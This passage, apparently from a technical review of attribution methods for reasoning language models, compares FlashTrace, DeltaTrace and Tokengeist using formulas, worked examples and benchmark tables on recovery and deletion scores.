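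The experiment used a single example, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The main text presents AttnLRP as the method throughout, but according to the appendix, the recovery figures came from perturbation. The paper also assigns the other 81% of the credit in the first column to reasoning tokens, although a direct answer should have no reasoning tokens.

### The cost of one pass per token

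Tracing credit through the reasoning requires an attribution map for each reasoning token. With $M$ tokens to explain and $N$ tokens of context, the computation grows with $M \times N$. Pan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients can take more than ten hours for a 5,000-token response.

When one map for the whole response is enough, differentiating the summed log-probability avoids a separate backward pass for each token. The same shortcut could in principle help trace credit through the reasoning tokens, by weighting each one's log-probability by the credit it received and differentiating the weighted sum in one backward pass. But the tokens' maps would no longer have equal totals, so a reasoning token with large gradients would count for more than its weight.

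### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues propose FlashTrace, a method that uses the internal vectors and attention weights from an ordinary run of the model without computing gradients. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that follows contributions from layer to layer.

At each layer, the vector $y$ at a position is a sum of contributions, many of which come from other positions. FlashTrace scores a contribution $z$ by how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

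$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The norm here is the sum of absolute values. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, subtracting $z$ from $y$ reduces the norm from 4 to 2, so $z$ scores 2. A contribution that points against $y$ scores zero.

To explain a span of tokens at once, FlashTrace adds up their vectors and treats the result as one target. Attention makes this cheap. The contribution of source token $j$ to position $i$ is $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the same vector for every $i$. Therefore

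$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The program can add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and process each long vector only once. But opposite contributions to two tokens in the span can cancel, as they can in signed gradient maps.

The second part of the method is a series of recursive hops. A first pass explains the answer. The next pass explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it has just received. If $\rho_k$ is the share of credit on the reasoning after pass $k$, and $w^{(k)}$ contains the input scores from that pass, the final scores are

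$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1 w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Pan and colleagues use one hop by default. In the pens example, one hop would give 0.36 to "5" and 0.19 to the question. It would give nothing to "3" and "4", because their credit would still be on "12".

FlashTrace's clearest advantage is speed. It took less than 20 seconds for a span of 5,000 tokens, while IFR, the fastest alternative, took more than 38 minutes. The next table gives recovery rates in percent for Qwen3-8B on inputs of 1,024 tokens. HotpotQA is a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

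| Task | Perturbation | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of two keys | 39.1 | 47.1 | 21.5 | 48.3 |
| Find the values of eight keys | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Follow a variable for two steps | 6.0 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 69.8 |
| Follow a variable for ten steps | 1.1 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 51.4 |
| HotpotQA | 32.9 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 38.4 |

A random ranking would again recover about 10%. FlashTrace did far better than that on four of these tasks, but with eight keys all four methods recovered less than a random ranking would. Integrated Gradients is missing because it ran out of memory on most examples.

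Pan and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which favoured FlashTrace on most tasks but put the competing maps at a disadvantage. The tests measured the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, while the competing maps explained only the answer.

The hops themselves seem to have contributed little to the deletion results. In the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Pan and colleagues state that even one hop substantially improves faithfulness. Their own test on MoreHopQA, a dataset of questions with several reasoning steps, gave these results, where lower is better:

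| Hops | Average probability after deletion (RISE) | With a penalty for misaligned scores (MAS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

IFR had a RISE score of 0.146 on this dataset, so FlashTrace beat it even without any hops. FlashTrace's lead must come mainly from how it combines the answer's tokens. A slower version that traced every reasoning token separately reached 0.116, about 10% better than FlashTrace with one hop, but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72.

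### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, keep closer to backpropagation but replace its derivatives. They hold the recorded response $y$ fixed and run the model twice, once with the real prompt $x_1$ and once with a reference prompt $x_0$, in which end-of-sequence markers replace the tokens to be explained. The quantity to divide among those tokens is the change in the response's summed log-probability:

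$$\Delta F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_1, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t})$$

An ordinary backward pass multiplies derivatives, which describe very small changes. DeltaTrace multiplies secant slopes, which describe the change that took place between the two runs. If an operation turns $a$ into $h$, its secant slope is

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

This deals with saturation. For the earlier function $p = \sigma(10x)$, the derivative at $x = 1$ is close to zero, but the secant slope between 0 and 1 equals the full change in $p$.

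When an operation multiplies two inputs that both change, each input's score is its change times the average of the other input's actual and reference values. For $ab$ with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and a reference of zero, the scores are $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$, the same as from Integrated Gradients. Because every operation passes on exactly the change it received, the token scores add up to $\Delta F$. They keep their signs, so a user can add them over a sentence or passage.

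However, the two methods do not always agree. For the product $abc$, with all three inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each input a third of the credit. DeltaTrace's product rule gives $c$ a half and the others a quarter each if the program computes $(ab)c$, but gives $a$ the half if it computes $a(bc)$. DeltaTrace can therefore give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to relevance propagation.

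Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released, which cover 13 tasks. The table shows the RISE deletion score for Qwen3-8B on eight of those tasks. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Task | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.196 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Four keys | 0.263 | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
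| Eight keys | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Eight values of one key | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Variable, ten steps | 0.357 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of the 13 tasks but did worse than FlashTrace on all three that required the values of several keys. With eight keys, it also did worse than IFR and AttnLRP. It had the best MAS score on 11 tasks, all except those with four and eight keys, and the highest recovery rate on every retrieval and variable-tracking task. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of examples and DeltaTrace in 85.4%, a difference of one example out of 48.

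The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well because it inserts the same end-of-sequence markers and scores the same full response that DeltaTrace uses to compute its attributions. The figures for AttnLRP and IFR match those of Pan and colleagues, so the maps from these two methods probably again explained only the answer.

Liang and colleagues did not include a random ranking, so it is unclear how much of each deletion score a random ordering would have achieved. For recovery at a 10% budget, chance is again about 10%. With eight keys, DeltaTrace recovered 13.6%, and the other six methods each recovered less than 8%.

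Their results also suggest that a method can give the reasoning most of the credit and still rank the tokens in the passage well. When Pan and colleagues had the methods follow a variable for two steps, AttnLRP recovered 21% of the key tokens and FlashTrace 70%. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 10% budget but ranked only tokens in the body of the passage. AttnLRP then recovered 83% and FlashTrace, with three hops, 72%. The most likely explanation is that AttnLRP had given its highest scores to other parts of the input, such as the question.

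On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a form of recurrent memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks by RISE and on 12 by MAS. In a timing test with 16 examples on the older model, the two methods took about the same time, 11.4 and 12.2 seconds.

### Tracing credit across a conversation

The same problem arises when a chatbot uses tools over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that told a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the preceding tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. The claim was based on the customer's health reason and on an insurance entry that the assistant had looked up much earlier.

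Tokengeist attributes a claim to earlier turns, then attributes each of those turns in the same way until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. A tool result has no attention weights, so the trace jumps from the result to the request that produced it. This method raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. The jumps added at most 4 percentage points in the larger of the two datasets, so the repeated attribution accounts for nearly all of the gain.

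The main experiments used attention weights, not gradient scores. Language models produced the reference answers, and people only partly checked them, so the results measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Rescoring a response or generating a new one

There are two ways to test whether a word in the prompt mattered. One can change the word and measure the probability of the recorded response, or change it and let the model respond afresh. The pens example shows how far the results may differ. These are the outcomes one would expect:

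| Change to the prompt | Final "17", rescored | Whole response, rescored | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" becomes "6" | Hardly any change | Large fall at "+ 5" | Answers 18 |
| "pens" becomes "pencils" | Hardly any change | Large fall at "pens" | Still answers 17 |

Rescoring only the final token misses the "5" because the reasoning still contains the old result. Rescoring the whole response finds the "5" but also "pens", which affects the wording and not the number. Only the new response shows whether the answer would have been different.

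Rescoring is the right test of what supported an existing text, such as a report that a model has filed, and it is also the closest match to a gradient map. Generating a new response tests what would have happened with another prompt. This takes more compute, and a model that samples its words may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so the test needs several runs with the unchanged prompt as a control.

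CAGE, FlashTrace and VTrace pass credit back through the reasoning that the model wrote, but they leave out the "18" that it might have written instead. Their deletion tests, like those of DeltaTrace, also rescore a fixed response, so a high score does not establish that deleting the top-ranked tokens would change a newly generated answer.

In a long conversation, newly generated responses may not be usable. Tang and colleagues had two models rewrite every assistant turn in their test conversations, but the users' later messages replied to the original turns and often no longer fit. In the larger dataset, only 398 claims remained usable for one model and 319 for the other, compared with 3,099 in the main test.

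A developer can test each link in a single reasoning chain separately. To see whether the answer depends on the reasoning, they can change the first "17" to "18" and let the model finish. They can also change "5" to "6" in the prompt and let the model reason again, which shows whether the reasoning depends on the prompt. If the answer stays at "17" after the first change, the model was not simply copying, and an attribution map that gives the first "17" nearly all the credit is probably wrong.
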